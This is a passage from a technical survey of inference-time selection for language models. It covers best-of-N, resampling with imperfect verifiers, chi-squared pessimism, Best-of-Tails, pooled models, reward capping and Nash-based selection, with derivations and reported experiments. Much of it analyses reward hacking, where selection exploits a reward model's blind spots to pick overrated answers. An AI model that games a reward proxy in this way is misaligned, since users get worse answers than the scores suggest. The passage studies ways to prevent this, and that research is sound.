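Khattar and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from replaying saved decisions. Using the same situations and the same 75 candidates, they applied a rule that chose the best-scoring movement among those the simulator predicted to be safe. The rule chose a movement that was actually unsafe 95 times when only the first five candidates were available and 161 times when all 75 were. A safety filter based on the simulator's predictions can't catch these cases.

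### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Software tests and many other checks only accept or reject an answer, and a common method is to keep sampling until an answer passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that this cannot remove false positives, the wrong answers that pass the check. If 15% of a model's passing programs are wrong, more sampling doesn't change that figure, so the model will always be less accurate than a stronger one that is right 90% of the time on its first try.

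One study tested this on two sets of short Python problems, using the original tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set of tests to determine whether programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they drew.

Iyengar has since worked out the exact success rate. Let p be the chance that a sample is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is both right and accepted with probability a = τ·p, and accepted at all with probability s = a + f·(1 − p). Picking at random among the accepted answers in N samples succeeds with probability

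(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N).

On any one problem, this never falls as N grows. It levels off at a/s, which is much lower for harder problems. With τ = 1 and f = 0.05, a/s is 83% for an easier problem with p = 0.2 and 17% for a hard one with p = 0.01.

More sampling can do harm when wrong answers are penalized. If an equal mix of those two kinds of problem is scored +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for giving up, the average score peaks at 0.17 when N = 7 and drops to almost zero with unlimited sampling. The easier problems are mostly solved early, so later samples mainly add wrong answers to the hard ones. In practice, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation. At lower penalties, the best number varied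 widely between models.

This problem persists with better models because their mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from the old Vicuna-7B model passed the original tests, compared with 31% from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a weak model writes far more wrong programs. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. With reward models, Iyengar could remove the difference between a stronger and a weaker generator by adjusting the passing score for each, but a fixed set of tests doesn't allow that adjustment.

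Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement changed the success rate on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges agreed less on wrong answers, and the majority vote added 4.8 points at N = 64.

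*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) derives a sampling method's exact regret from these error rates and coverage. A proof checker is the best case because it accepts no wrong proofs. This means f is zero, the ceiling is 100%, and extra samples use more computation but don't make the chosen answer worse.

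## Which selection rules keep the extra samples from doing harm?

In the blind-spot example, where 5% of responses are good and 0.1% are worthless but overrated, best-of-N returns a good answer at most 91% of the time. Its only setting, N, controls both how many responses it draws and how strongly it favours the highest score. Huang and colleagues' selection rule, *inference-time pessimism*, separates these by using N to set the amount of computation and a second parameter, β, to limit how far selection moves the output from the reference policy. With β = 0.02, the rule returns a good answer about 97.5% of the time in this example, however large N becomes.

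The term "pessimism" comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must learn from a fixed set of past data. There, it means trusting a high estimated value less when little data supports it.

### A penalty that tracks the reward model's errors

Like the tilted distribution, the pessimistic policy maximises the average score minus β times a distance from the reference policy. The distance is the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared) instead of the KL divergence:

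χ²(π, π_ref) = ½ · E[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²] = ½ · (C_π − 1), with y drawn from π_ref.

Here C_π is the coverage coefficient of π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the average score error on responses drawn from π is at most √(C_π·ε²), so the penalty rises with C_π, the same quantity that multiplies the reward model's error. KL divergence rises only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response is under π than under the reference policy. A policy that always answers from the blind spot has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, compared with 3.0 for one that always gives a good answer. The corresponding χ² divergences are 499.5 and 9.5.

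The best policy under this penalty again has an exact formula. Let w(y) be the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

1. The objective is the average of w·r̂ − (β/2)·(w − 1)² over the reference policy's responses.

2. The ratios must average 1 for π to be a probability distribution. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for this constraint, setting the derivative for each response to zero gives r̂ − β(w − 1) − ν = 0.

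3. Solving for w gives (r̂ − λ)/β, where λ = ν − β. If this is negative, the best permitted value is zero.

The result is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · relu((r̂(x, y) − λ)/β),

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Responses that score below λ get no probability, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line.

### Running the rule on samples

The program chooses β but has to estimate λ, which differs between prompts. It draws N responses, scores them, and finds the λ that makes their average weight exactly 1. It first assumes every response has a positive weight, which gives λ = (average score) − β. If some scores fall below that λ, it removes the lowest-scoring group and solves for λ again with the rest.

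Suppose 1,000 draws match the example's proportions exactly, with 949 scores of 0, 50 of 0.9 and one of 1. The average score is 0.046, so at β = 0.02 the first attempt gives λ = 0.026, which is above 0, and the zeros drop out. The second attempt gives λ = (0.046 − 0.02)/0.051 ≈ 0.51, which is below all the remaining scores, so the search ends.

Rejection sampling then produces the answer, accepting each draw with probability (r̂ − λ)/(R_max − λ), where R_max is the highest possible score. In the example, it always accepts an overrated response, accepts a good one 80% of the time, and never accepts one that scores 0. Since good responses are 50 times as common as overrated ones, they make up about 97.5% of the accepted answers.

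The program accepts about one draw in 25. A larger N makes it less likely that every draw is rejected and improves the estimate of λ, but it doesn't make the program more selective. With 100 draws, the chance of accepting none is about 1.6%. If that happens, the theoretical version returns one more draw from the reference policy, while Huang and colleagues' experiments use best-of-N.

### Linear and exponential weights

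The overrated responses score only 0.1 more than the good ones. Linear weights with λ = 0.51 give each overrated response 1.26 times the weight of a good one. Exponential weights give it exp(0.1/β) times the weight, which is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.02. Comparing the rules at the same β is unfair because β scales a penalty on a different measure of distance in each. With the best β for each, the tilted distribution gives a good answer 94.8% of the time and the pessimistic policy 97.8%.

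The difference is much larger when the reward model's error is larger. If it scored the overrated responses 2 instead of 1, the pessimistic policy would still give a good answer 93% of the time at β = 0.02. The tilted distribution would give one only about 37% of the time even with a newly chosen β, and almost never with the old one.

Sampling with linear weights also takes fewer draws. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as under the reference policy, so rejection sampling needs roughly 1/β draws. For the tilted distribution, that number can grow like exp(1/β). Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tilted distribution can fail to achieve the best possible regret whatever β is.

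### The guarantee

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of inference-time pessimism is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

provided that N is at least a constant times (1/β)·log(1/(β·ε)). As before, C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy π*.

The proof is short if the program can sample from the pessimistic policy exactly. That policy has the highest penalised score, so its average score is at least that of π* minus (β/2)·C, plus (β/2)·C_π. Replacing scores by true rewards costs at most √(C·ε²) for π* and √(C_π·ε²) for the pessimistic policy. The regret is therefore at most

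√(C·ε²) + (β/2)·C + √(C_π·ε²) − (β/2)·C_π.

The last two terms together never exceed ε²/(2β), whatever the value of C_π. When selection moves far from the reference policy, the penalty grows faster than the possible loss from errors.

Choosing β = ε/√C balances the terms and gives a regret of order √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound for every algorithm up to a constant. In the example, this β is about 0.007, and the policy gives a good answer 97% of the time. It needs about √C/ε samples, ignoring logarithms. Best-of-N needs only about ε^(−2/3) samples to reach its own, weaker guarantee, but Huang and colleagues show that some dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. If the number of samples N is below about 1/ε, any algorithm has a regret of at least about 1/N on some problems.

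For a fixed β, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large N. Huang and colleagues call this *scaling-monotonic*, which slightly overstates the result. If the rule's regret starts below the bound, more samples can still increase it, but not beyond the bound.

### What happened in the experiments

Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and ran each method on repeated subsamples. The table shows the relative change in GSM8K accuracy from a single draw to N = 8,192, with standard errors.

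| Language model | Reward model | Pessimism | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST (1.4B) | +0.87% ± 0.94 | −5.61% ± 1.13 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Gemma-RM (2B) | +5.61% ± 0.92 | +4.10% ± 1.08 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Llama-RM (3B) | +12.03% ± 0.90 | +12.12% ± 0.95 |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM (8B) | +12.44% ± 0.88 | +13.12% ± 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B | OASST (1.4B) | +4.15% ± 1.77 | −12.10% ± 1.96 |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM (8B) | +53.19% ± 1.77 | +63.69% ± 1.76 |

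Pessimism clearly prevented the damage from the weakest reward model. With Phi-3-Mini and the stronger reward models, pessimism and best-of-N were often indistinguishable, both here and on harder maths and multiple-choice questions. With Mistral-7B and the strongest reward model, best-of-N did much better. Pessimism behaves much like best-of-N when β is small enough, so the values tested probably did not go low enough for that pair.

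The comparison favours pessimism because the researchers reported its results at the best-performing β but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples, far beyond the point where its performance peaks with a weak reward model. They say the two methods perform similarly when N is also well chosen, as their theory predicts for tasks with right or wrong answers. A test on open-ended requests was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

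The performance of pessimism also depended on β. Over a range of values, it declined less than that of best-of-N as N grew, but preventing any decline usually required tuning β. With some reward models, extra samples do no harm even under best-of-N. On one GSM8K prompt that the researchers examined closely, ARMO-RM always gave its highest score to a correct answer, so best-of-N with enough samples would always have been right.

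Yu and colleagues apply pessimism to individual responses by combining the reward with a penalty from random network distillation, which uses a network's prediction error to measure how unfamiliar an input is. In their tests, this resisted reward hacking better than the alternatives, including χ² sampling and soft best-of-N. Combining the penalty with either of those methods gave about the same stability as using it alone.

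### Choosing between optimism and pessimism for each prompt

A rule that is cautious on every prompt gives up improvements wherever the reward model is reliable. *Best-of-Tails*, a method that JPMorganChase researchers published in March 2026, is designed to adjust the amount of caution based on how the scores are distributed.

The method rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and models the chance of a score within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). The share of responses that score above 0.9 is one in 100,000 when κ is 0.2, 10% when κ is 1, and 63% when κ is 5. The paper describes a large κ as a "heavy tail", which here means that many responses score close to the maximum. With a light tail, high scores are very rare. This differs from the usual statistical meaning of a heavy tail, which is that extreme values, though rare, are more common and more extreme than under a normal distribution.

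The program estimates κ from the K highest of N scores with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extremes:

κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ log[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − rᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the top K scores and r₍K+1₎ is the next one down. It then sets α = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), with κ₀ a fixed reference value, and picks a candidate with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)·r̂/β]^(1/(α−1)).

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential one used in soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 it is linear. The underlying penalty is the Tsallis divergence, which includes KL and χ² as special cases.

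The choice rests on a comparison of upper bounds on regret. When scores crowd near the top (a heavy tail), the bound for exponential weights contains a distortion term that grows like 1/β² as β shrinks, while the matching term for linear weights stays bounded. When high scores are rare (a light tail), the two have similar distortion and exponential weights gain more. *Best-of-Tails* therefore uses pessimism for heavy tails and optimism for light ones.

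In tests with three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and N up to 1,024, the method avoided most of best-of-N's decline and reached a higher peak accuracy than the pessimistic baseline. It beat every alternative on MATH with Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM, but only matched best-of-N or the pessimistic rule with some other pairs.

However, the pessimistic baseline in *Best-of-Tails* is weaker than Huang and colleagues' rule, because it makes each weight proportional to the score and omits the threshold λ. The omission matters because the weights are linear. A response scoring 0.9 can never get more than twice the weight of one scoring 0.45, whereas Huang and colleagues' rule can give the second a weight of zero. With exponential weights the omission would be harmless, since subtracting a constant from every score cancels when the weights are rescaled. The finding that pessimism levels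 off early may therefore be due in large part to the missing threshold.

Scores crowded near the top also don't always justify caution. The reward model may be too generous, or the question may be easy and most answers good, and κ̂ doesn't distinguish these cases. The experiments on verifiable tasks set κ₀ to the median estimate across prompts, which puts half the prompts above α = 1.5 regardless of the reward model's quality. The researchers note that κ̂ is noisy below about 50 samples and unreliable when scores form several clusters, as they do in the blind-spot example.

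### Tempering the reference and pooling models

Other rules change what the program scores. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, from May 2026, Wang and colleagues replace the tilted distribution with one proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^a · exp(b·r̂(x, y)),

where b plays the role of 1/β. The exponent a *tempers* the reference policy. Above 1, it favours responses that the reference policy considers likely, and below 1 it weakens that preference. This protects against overrated responses only if they are individually less likely than the good ones.

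The same formula extends to several models by adding their scores, each with its own weight. A language model's score is the log-probability it assigns to the response. Statisticians call this a logarithmic opinion pool. The weights usually have to be non-negative and sum to 1, but here they can take any value, so the pooled distribution can be more concentrated than those of the individual models. Wang and colleagues call this version a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP.

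The method sets the weights using a small calibration set of questions with known answers. It samples candidates for each question, marks them right or wrong, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the average true reward. This extends HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, which in this setting amounts to fixing a = 1 and tuning a non-negative b.

One experiment paired an image-and-text model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy the researchers could control. On multiple-choice science questions, LLaVA alone scored 63.4% when sampling and 66.1% when picking its most likely answer. Choosing answers by reward alone matched the reward model's accuracy. The calibrated combination generally did better than either. When the reward model's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, calibration made b negative, so a high reward counted as evidence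 against an answer.

Pooling works best when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each model alone is right 84% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Under Wang and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, a pool of four is right 98% of the time if the models' log-odds are uncorrelated, but only 90% if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models is right no more than 92% of the time.

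A second experiment pooled four small language models on GSM8K, with 200 questions for calibration and 1,119 for testing. One model at a time generated up to 200 candidates, and all four scored them.

| Model that generates | One draw | Best-of-N with the best scorer | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 55.5% |
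| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 71.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

Calibrated weights clearly beat equal weights for the three weaker generators. But they improved on the best single scorer by at most about three percentage points, and much of the benefit came from Phi-3.5-mini. When Gemma generated the candidates, Phi-3.5-mini's weight was 33.9 and Gemma's own was close to zero. A user with access to Phi-3.5-mini would get better results from one of its answers than from any of the pools built on a weaker generator.

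### Capping the reward

Capping rewards removes the advantage of an extreme score. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (February 2026), a different team, Wang and colleagues, ask which reward between 0 and a cap B would give users the best results if the model responds with the tilted distribution. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other then responds.

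The best shaped reward provably has only two levels. Responses that score above a threshold m get B, and those below get 0. The threshold m must equal the resulting policy's average original score. The program finds m by repeatedly halving an interval, using the scores of a few samples from the reference policy.

With the cap, the shaped reward lies between 0 and B, so no response becomes more than exp(B/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, and the KL divergence from that policy is at most B/β. The coverage coefficient is therefore also at most exp(B/β), which limits the loss from scoring errors.

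In the blind-spot example with B/β = 6.9, the threshold is about 0.89. Good and overrated responses both score above it and get the same reward, so their relative frequency stays at 50 to 1, and 96% of answers are good. The threshold reaches 0.9 when B/β is about 9.05, and beyond that the shaped reward starts to separate the overrated responses from the good ones again.

In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, while the user values them at 1 and 2. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives the neutral answer 23% of the time. Shaping the rewards to 0 and 3 raises this to 69%, and raises the user's average value from 1.23 to 1.69. With only two answers, cutting β to 1/3 would have the same effect. Shaping differs from lowering β only when there are more than two responses and shaping gives some of them the same reward.

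For the experiments, the researchers replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve and added it to two token-level methods, ARGS and controlled decoding. The average rewards with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions from Reddit were as follows.

| Reward used for steering | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Plain cap at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Smooth threshold at the average score | 3.30 | 3.18 |
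| Smooth threshold at m | 3.40 | 3.37 |

The unsteered model averaged 2.95. A plain cap did little for ARGS and hurt controlled decoding, because it erased differences among good responses. But the same reward model both guided the text and scored these results. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the shaped version better than the unshaped one or tied with it 66.8% of the time on average. The original ARGS tests also counted ties as full successes.

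The optimality proof assumes that the original score is the user's true value, which limits its relevance to reward hacking. The theory accounts for errors in the score only through the choice of B, and it gives no formula for choosing B.

### Setting the parameters without the true reward

All four methods reduce the influence of extreme scores, but each has at least one parameter whose best value depends on how trustworthy those scores are.

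| Method | What it needs besides scores for the samples | How the experiments set its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time pessimism | The highest possible score | Best β in hindsight |
| *Best-of-Tails* | The highest possible score | κ₀ from the median prompt, K = √N |
| SLOP | Each pooled language model's probability for every candidate | 200 questions with known answers |
| Threshold reward | A cap B and a curve steepness | A validation set |

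Scores alone can't determine the best β for pessimism. Suppose the blind-spot responses were truly worth 1 and the responses scoring 0.9 were worthless. Every score would be the same as before, but the best β would now be 0.0001 or less, which puts all the probability on the highest score. Any procedure that sets β from scores alone would pick the same value in both cases and be badly wrong in one of them. The theoretical choice β = ε/√C also requires more than the scores, since ε depends on the true reward.

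A rough value of β may be enough. In the original example, pessimism gives a good answer at least 96% of the time for any β from 0.005 to 0.046, a ninefold range. At β = 0.05, the share of good answers falls to 90% as responses that score 0 start to receive some weight. By comparison, Best-of-N stays above 85% only for N between about 43 and 160.

Finding that range still takes some examples of known quality, and they have to include the errors that matter. If a developer checks one response to each of 200 prompts, the chance of seeing any from a blind spot that covers 0.1% of responses is 18%. Checking 200 responses to each prompt would turn up about 40 such responses. This takes little work for maths problems with an answer key, but for open-ended requests people would have to judge 40,000 responses.

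## Is best-of-N a poor method or close to the best possible?

Huang and colleagues consider best-of-N suboptimal because they prove that on some problems its regret shrinks no faster than ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error, while inference-time pessimism reaches the best possible rate, ε. A year later, in March 2026, Sriraman and Block proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any selection rule, up to a logarithmic factor. The results don't contradict each other because the papers measure performance and reward-model error differently. Huang and colleagues use expected true reward and squared error, while Sriraman and Block use the win rate against the reference policy and how often the reward model puts two responses in the wrong order.

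### Average quality or number of wins

A response that is better than 99% of the reference policy's output has a win rate of about 99%. A one-in-a-million response can add at most one percentage point to the win rate, however good it is, but it could raise the expected reward enormously. Sriraman and Block point out that the earlier lower bounds rely on rare responses with very high rewards, which hardly affect the win rate.

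Win rate and expected reward rank selection rules the same way when every response is either right or wrong. If the reference policy is right with probability p and a selection rule is right with probability q, the rule's win rate is (1 − p + q)/2, which rises with q, as expected reward does. Both papers find a tuned best-of-N close to optimal in that case. The papers disagree about open-ended tasks, where responses have many degrees of quality.

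The case for win rate is that it matches the available data, which are mostly comparisons, and doesn't require a numerical r* to exist. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval also report how often one model's replies beat another's.

The case for expected reward is that the size of a loss sometimes matters a great deal, and win rate counts all losses equally. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers to a medical question are good (worth 1), 0.1% are dangerous (worth −100), and the rest are worth 0. A rule that returns a good answer 98% of the time and a dangerous one 2% of the time has a win rate of about 96%, but its average reward is −1.02, compared with −0.05 for a single draw from the reference policy.

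### Counting misordered pairs

For a reward function r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if y scores higher than y′, ½ if they tie, and 0 otherwise. The *pairwise ranking error* is

ε_pw = E|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|, with y and y′ drawn independently from π_ref.

A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair that ties under only one of the two functions counts as ½. In the blind-spot example, 5% of responses are good and 0.1% are worthless but overrated. The reward model reverses the order of overrated and good responses, which make up 0.01% of pairs. It also scores overrated responses above other worthless ones, although they should tie, and these make up 0.19% of pairs. The total is ε_pw ≈ 0.0001 + ½ × 0.0019 = 0.00105.

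Sriraman and Block prefer this measure partly because it does not depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the reward model's scores by 10 would not change the responses best-of-N returns or ε_pw, but it would raise the squared error from 0.001 to about 3.4.

However, pairwise error can also penalise mistakes that hardly matter. Suppose 10% of responses are excellent, the other 90% differ only slightly from one another in quality, and the reward model adds a little noise to each score. Even when the squared error is arbitrarily small, the noise can reverse enough of the near-ties to keep the pairwise error at about 0.2. So neither measure bounds the other. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not bound the loss in expected reward, because rankings don't show how much better one response is than another.

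Some evidence suggests that pairwise error is the more useful measure for choosing a reward model. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested best-of-32 with 14 reward models on five benchmarks with checkable answers. Ranking the models by pairwise accuracy matched their ranking by actual regret fairly closely, with a median rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 when they were ranked by the ordinary correlation between scores and correctness. The paper didn't test squared error, and every answer was either right or wrong, so the results don't resolve the question for open-ended tasks. The reward models were also often weak. In 30 of 70 cases, best-of-32 did worse than always returning the sample in one fixed position, such as the seventh, with the position chosen in hindsight.

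### How much of the target is out of reach

The theory also needs a measure of how hard it is to match a good comparison policy π* using draws from π_ref. Sriraman and Block use the *E_M divergence*,

E_M(π*, π_ref) = E[max(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − M, 0)], with y drawn from π_ref.

A policy respects a cap of M if it makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. E_M is the total amount by which π*'s probabilities exceed this cap. It is also the smallest total-variation distance between π* and a policy that respects the cap.

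If π* is the reference policy restricted to the good 5%, it makes each good response 20 times as likely, so E_M is 0.5 at M = 10 and zero for M ≥ 20. Adding the very rare brilliant responses that raised C∞ from 20 to 10,000 in the earlier example raises E_M at M = 20 to only about 0.001. Requiring a small E_M is therefore much milder than requiring the uniform coverage that Huang and colleagues need for their better best-of-N bound.

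### Why tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal for win rate

Regret is now the win rate of π* minus the win rate of best-of-N. The upper bound comes from a comparison with π*_M, the policy closest to π* that satisfies the cap M. Sriraman and Block split the regret into three parts.

1. Replace π* by π*_M, and true rewards by scores. The cap costs at most E_M. Since π*_M makes no response more than M times as likely, misordered pairs cost at most M·ε_pw.

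2. Compare π*_M with best-of-N, using the scores alone. Rejection sampling could imitate π*_M from the same N draws, with a loss of at most ½·e^(−N/M) because it may accept none of them. Best-of-N returns the top score among those draws, so it does at least as well.

3. Go back from scores to true rewards for best-of-N. It makes no response more than N times as likely, so this costs at most N·ε_pw.

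The total is E_M + (M + N)·ε_pw + ½·e^(−N/M). In the blind-spot example with M = 20, this is smallest at N ≈ 63, where it equals 0.11. The actual regret there is 0.05, and the best N is 77, so the bound is a reasonable guide in this case. Setting M = N/log(1/ε_pw) gives the theorem as published, in which the regret is at most a constant times

N·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π*, π_ref).

The coverage coefficient C gives a simpler version, because E_M is at most C/M. With the best N, the regret is about √(C·ε_pw), up to logarithmic factors.

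The matching lower bound holds for every selection rule. For any error level ε below ½, there is a problem with ε_pw ≤ ε on which the rule's regret is at least one sixth of the smallest value of M·ε + E_M over all M ≥ 1. The proof uses a reward model that gives every response the same score. Any rule must leave some large region of responses at no more than twice their original probability. In the constructed problem, the only good responses are a small set within that region, with total probability at most ε, and π* strongly favours them. Since all scores are equal, the rule cannot use them to locate this set. The proof assumes that each individual response has negligible probability, which is reasonable for long text.

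Best-of-N also uses about as few samples as possible. Suppose the reward model is perfect and one response in M is good. If none of the N draws is good, no selection rule can return a good response, so any method needs roughly M·log(1/δ) draws to reduce regret to δ.

"Optimal" here refers to the worst case and ignores constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large enough to matter to users. In the blind-spot example, best-of-N gives a good answer at most 91% of the time, compared with about 98% for pessimism with the best β.

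The theorems are also weaker for comparisons with a strong outside model, as in AlpacaEval. Sriraman and Block extend them to any opponent q, but the error term grows by a factor of L, the largest value of q(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). L is very large if q often writes responses that π_ref almost never writes. They call a similar assumption in the earlier paper unlikely to hold for long responses.

### Drawing at random from the top of the ranking

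Best-of-N still gets worse when N is too large, whichever measure we use. Sriraman and Block fix this with a simple rule that draws N responses, ranks them by score with random tie-breaking, and returns one of the top N/M (rounded up) at random. With M = 20 and N = 1,000, it picks from the top 50.

As N grows, the output distribution approaches the reference policy restricted to the top 1/M of its probability mass by score. This policy also maximises the average score minus R_max·E_M(π, π_ref), where R_max is the highest possible reward. The penalty is large enough that raising a response above M times its original probability never improves this objective, so the best policy gives the highest-scoring responses exactly M times their original probability and gives all others zero.

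The regret is at most a constant times

E_M(π*, π_ref) + M·ε_pw + 1/N.

The number of draws now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as the number of draws grows. No response becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so extra draws only make the estimate of the top 1/M of responses more precise.

In the blind-spot example with M = 20, the top 5% of responses consists of the 0.1% that are overrated and 4.9% that are good. The rule therefore gives a good answer 98% of the time when N is large. With N = 1,000 the figure is only about 93%, because the top 50 often includes a few responses that score 0. Setting M = 25 makes this less likely by keeping only the top 40, and gives 97% at the same N.

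The best M still varies by prompt because it depends on how common good responses are, and the program doesn't have that information. At M = 10, half of the top tenth is worthless, and at M = 100, a tenth of the selected responses are overrated. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where users don't need protection against a large N. Their paper contains no experiments, so how the rule performs with real reward models is an open question.

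### Where χ² regularisation does much worse

Sriraman and Block also prove that χ² regularisation, the basis of inference-time pessimism, can be worse than the top-1/M rule by an arbitrarily large factor when measured by win rate. The example they construct has three kinds of response, and the numbers below follow its pattern.

| Response | Reference probability | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
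| Ordinary | 95% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good | 4.9% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |

At the best β, the χ² weights are proportional to the scores, so each overrated response gets ten times the weight of a good one, and 17% of the answers are overrated. A smaller β gives the overrated responses even more weight, and a larger β gives some weight to ordinary responses. The top-1/M rule uses only the order of the scores, and 2% of its answers are overrated when M = 20. The win-rate regret is 0.17 for χ², 0.08 for best-of-N with the best N, and 0.02 for the top-1/M rule.

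This is consistent with the guarantee that Huang and colleagues proved, because the scores here are far from the true rewards. Their mean squared error is about 0.28, and at that level the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. If the reward model scored good responses 0.9 instead of 0.1, the ranking would be the same and χ² would do about as well as the top-1/M rule. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the gaps between scores are meaningful. They are if the reward model estimates a real quantity, such as the fraction of tests a program passes, but they may not be if the developers only trained it to rank.

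Existing experiments don't show which of the two views is right, because Huang and colleagues ran their main tests on tasks with right or wrong answers. They suggest grading whole proofs instead of final answers, where they expect pessimism to have a larger advantage.

### When preferences go in circles

Expected reward and win rate, as defined so far, both assume that some reward r* ranks the responses, but a group of people may have no such ranking. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If a program always returns the same answer, there is another answer that two thirds of users prefer.

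A program can avoid this by choosing at random. If it returns each answer a third of the time, no alternative beats it more than half the time. In a game where two players each submit an answer and the one users prefer wins, both players choosing this way is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching strategy alone. The equilibrium probabilities need not be equal. If A beat B 90% of the time, B beat C 60% of the time and C beat A 70% of the time, they would be 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C.

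*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to sampled responses. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. Its first algorithm, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses, queries the preference model on every pair, and finds the equilibrium weights by linear programming. It then picks one of the responses at random using those weights. For N = 64 this takes 2,016 comparisons, whereas best-of-N needs 64 scores.

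Solving the linear program becomes slow for large N because the running time grows like N^3.5. Nash Mirror Descent instead approximates the equilibrium with simple updates.

1. Start with equal weights on the N responses, and store a copy as the anchor.

2. For each response y, compute r(y), the estimated chance that it beats a response drawn with the current weights.

3. Multiply each anchor weight by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale to get the new anchor. Apply the same factor to the new anchor to get the weights for the next round, on the guess that the next round will resemble this one.

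4. After T rounds, average the weights from all the rounds.

The averaging matters because the weights in a single round can keep chasing each other around the cycle.

#### The guarantees

Hosseini and colleagues measure success by the duality gap, which is the win rate of the strongest opponent against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that opponent. It is 1/3 for always answering A in the three-way cycle, and zero at equilibrium. Let ε now be the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs from π_ref, and let C_uni be the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest response. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 3·ε·C_uni for Best-of-Nash and 5·ε·C_uni for Nash Mirror Descent, provided that

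N ≥ 4·log(2/ε)·C_uni.

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than ε·C_uni/(2√2) in general. In their hard case, the preference model slightly favours one response over all the others. That preference may be correct, or a second response may narrowly beat the favoured one, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two cases.

For three equally likely answers and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires 64 samples and limits the gap for Best-of-Nash to 0.09. It is useless for free-form text because C_uni is at least as large as the number of possible responses, so N would have to exceed that number. The theory covers short lists of options, and the support for using these methods on ordinary text comes from experiments.

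#### The results

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, N = 64 and 100 prompts from each of three datasets. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared the chosen responses with reference answers from the datasets. The last column shows results for Borda, a simpler rule that returns the response with the highest average chance of beating the other samples.

| Dataset | One draw | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda |
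|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

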